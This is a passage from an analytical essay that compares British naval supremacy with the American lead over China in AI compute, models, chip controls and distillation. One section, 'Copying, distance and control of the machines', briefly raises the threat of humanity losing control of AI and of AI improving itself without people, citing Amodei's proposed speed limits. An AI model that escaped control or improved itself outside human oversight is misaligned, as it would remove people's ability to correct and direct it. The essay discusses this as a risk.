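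*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue opponents while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy. British naval supremacy was closer to subnuclear dominance, because Britain could defeat many countries overseas but could not disarm the armies of Russia or Germany. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy. Britain never came close to creating such a hierarchy, so its history is poor evidence about whether superintelligence could.

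### What the naval record supports

The British case would be a precedent for lasting AI dominance only if Britain's lead lasted, rivals accepted it, and Britain could use it to control them. Britain had the largest navy for a century, but France had almost caught up by 1862. Rivals seldom allied against British sea power, but France looked for cheap ways to deny Britain the use of the sea. By 1905, Britain relied on American and Japanese consent in waters it had once commanded. The navy could close an enemy's ports and ruin its trade, but it could not defeat Russia without a French army or make other great powers adopt free trade.

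Control is also the least developed part of the argument about AI. *Winning arms races*, a piece on Gwern Branwen's website, raises the question of what the winner would do before its rivals built their own AGIs, and whether it would simply enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People who think a lead in AI would be decisive could answer that nuclear war was a terrible way to enforce a monopoly, and that superintelligence might offer milder ways, such as sabotage or persuasion.

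### The American lead in late 2026

The United States leads China by much more in computing power (compute) than in model quality. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. The US total is roughly six or seven times as large, unless Washington enforces its controls more strictly. The table shows how the gap might change.

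| American policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent compute from American companies | Grows slowly | 7 times | 5 times |
| Chinese firms rent compute from American companies | Grows quickly | 7 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips and rented compute | Grows slowly | 12 times | 17 times |
| Strict controls on chips and rented compute | Grows quickly | 12 times | 5 times |

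By comparison, Britain's share of naval capability was less than twice that of France in both 1856 and 1868.

China is weakest in making its own chips. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper urging democracies to protect their lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei would have 4 per cent of the American chip designer Nvidia's total compute capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The overall gap is smaller because Chinese firms also use American chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman calculate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

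American companies also spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

American and Chinese models are much closer. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

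But the gap may be growing when measured in time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expects it to grow from between three and six months to about nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Both are forecasts of the effects of new American restrictions, so they do not contradict the October figure.

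Compute gives only a rough idea of who can build the best model, because many companies share it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China has far fewer chips than the United States, but it could catch up by putting most of them into one project, much as France could keep its fleet together in Europe while British ships were scattered around the world. So far China has spread its effort across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese companies against three leading American ones. That makes China's effort hard to stop, but it also divides scarce chips among more users.

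### Copying, distance and control of the machines

Copying is much easier in AI than it was at sea. Even with drawings of the French ironclads, Britain needed years to build its own. An AI company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and a stolen model will run on any suitable chips. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit Chinese efficiency. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block distillation, chip smuggling and the renting of American chips abroad all at once.

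AI rivals also have no barrier like the sea between them. The sea made Britain safer and less frightening to its neighbours, but it also kept British power near the coast, as the Panjdeh crisis showed. A leader with a powerful AI could attack computers anywhere, including in places no battleship could reach. It would also be easier to attack than Britain was, and rivals would have more reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that some governments may take preventive action if they expect a strategic monopoly. Forethought shares this worry and recommends that the leading project share major benefits with other countries and give them credible assurances of their sovereignty.

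Britain also never had to fear that its own fleet would disobey it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in a race. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant. If humanity lost control, the British precedent would not apply, because no country would be dominant.

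This danger is one reason Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Rhodium Group explains that people who share his view think the United States can risk slowing down only if tighter controls slow China too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others reply that such controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips. But British censorship encouraged rivals to lay their own cables, which gives Huang's warning some support.

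With its lead in compute, America might be able to let rivals go first and then overtake them, as Andrew Lambert thinks the Victorian Admiralty did with French warships. But this would fail if a rival's new model helped it build the next one faster than American companies could respond.
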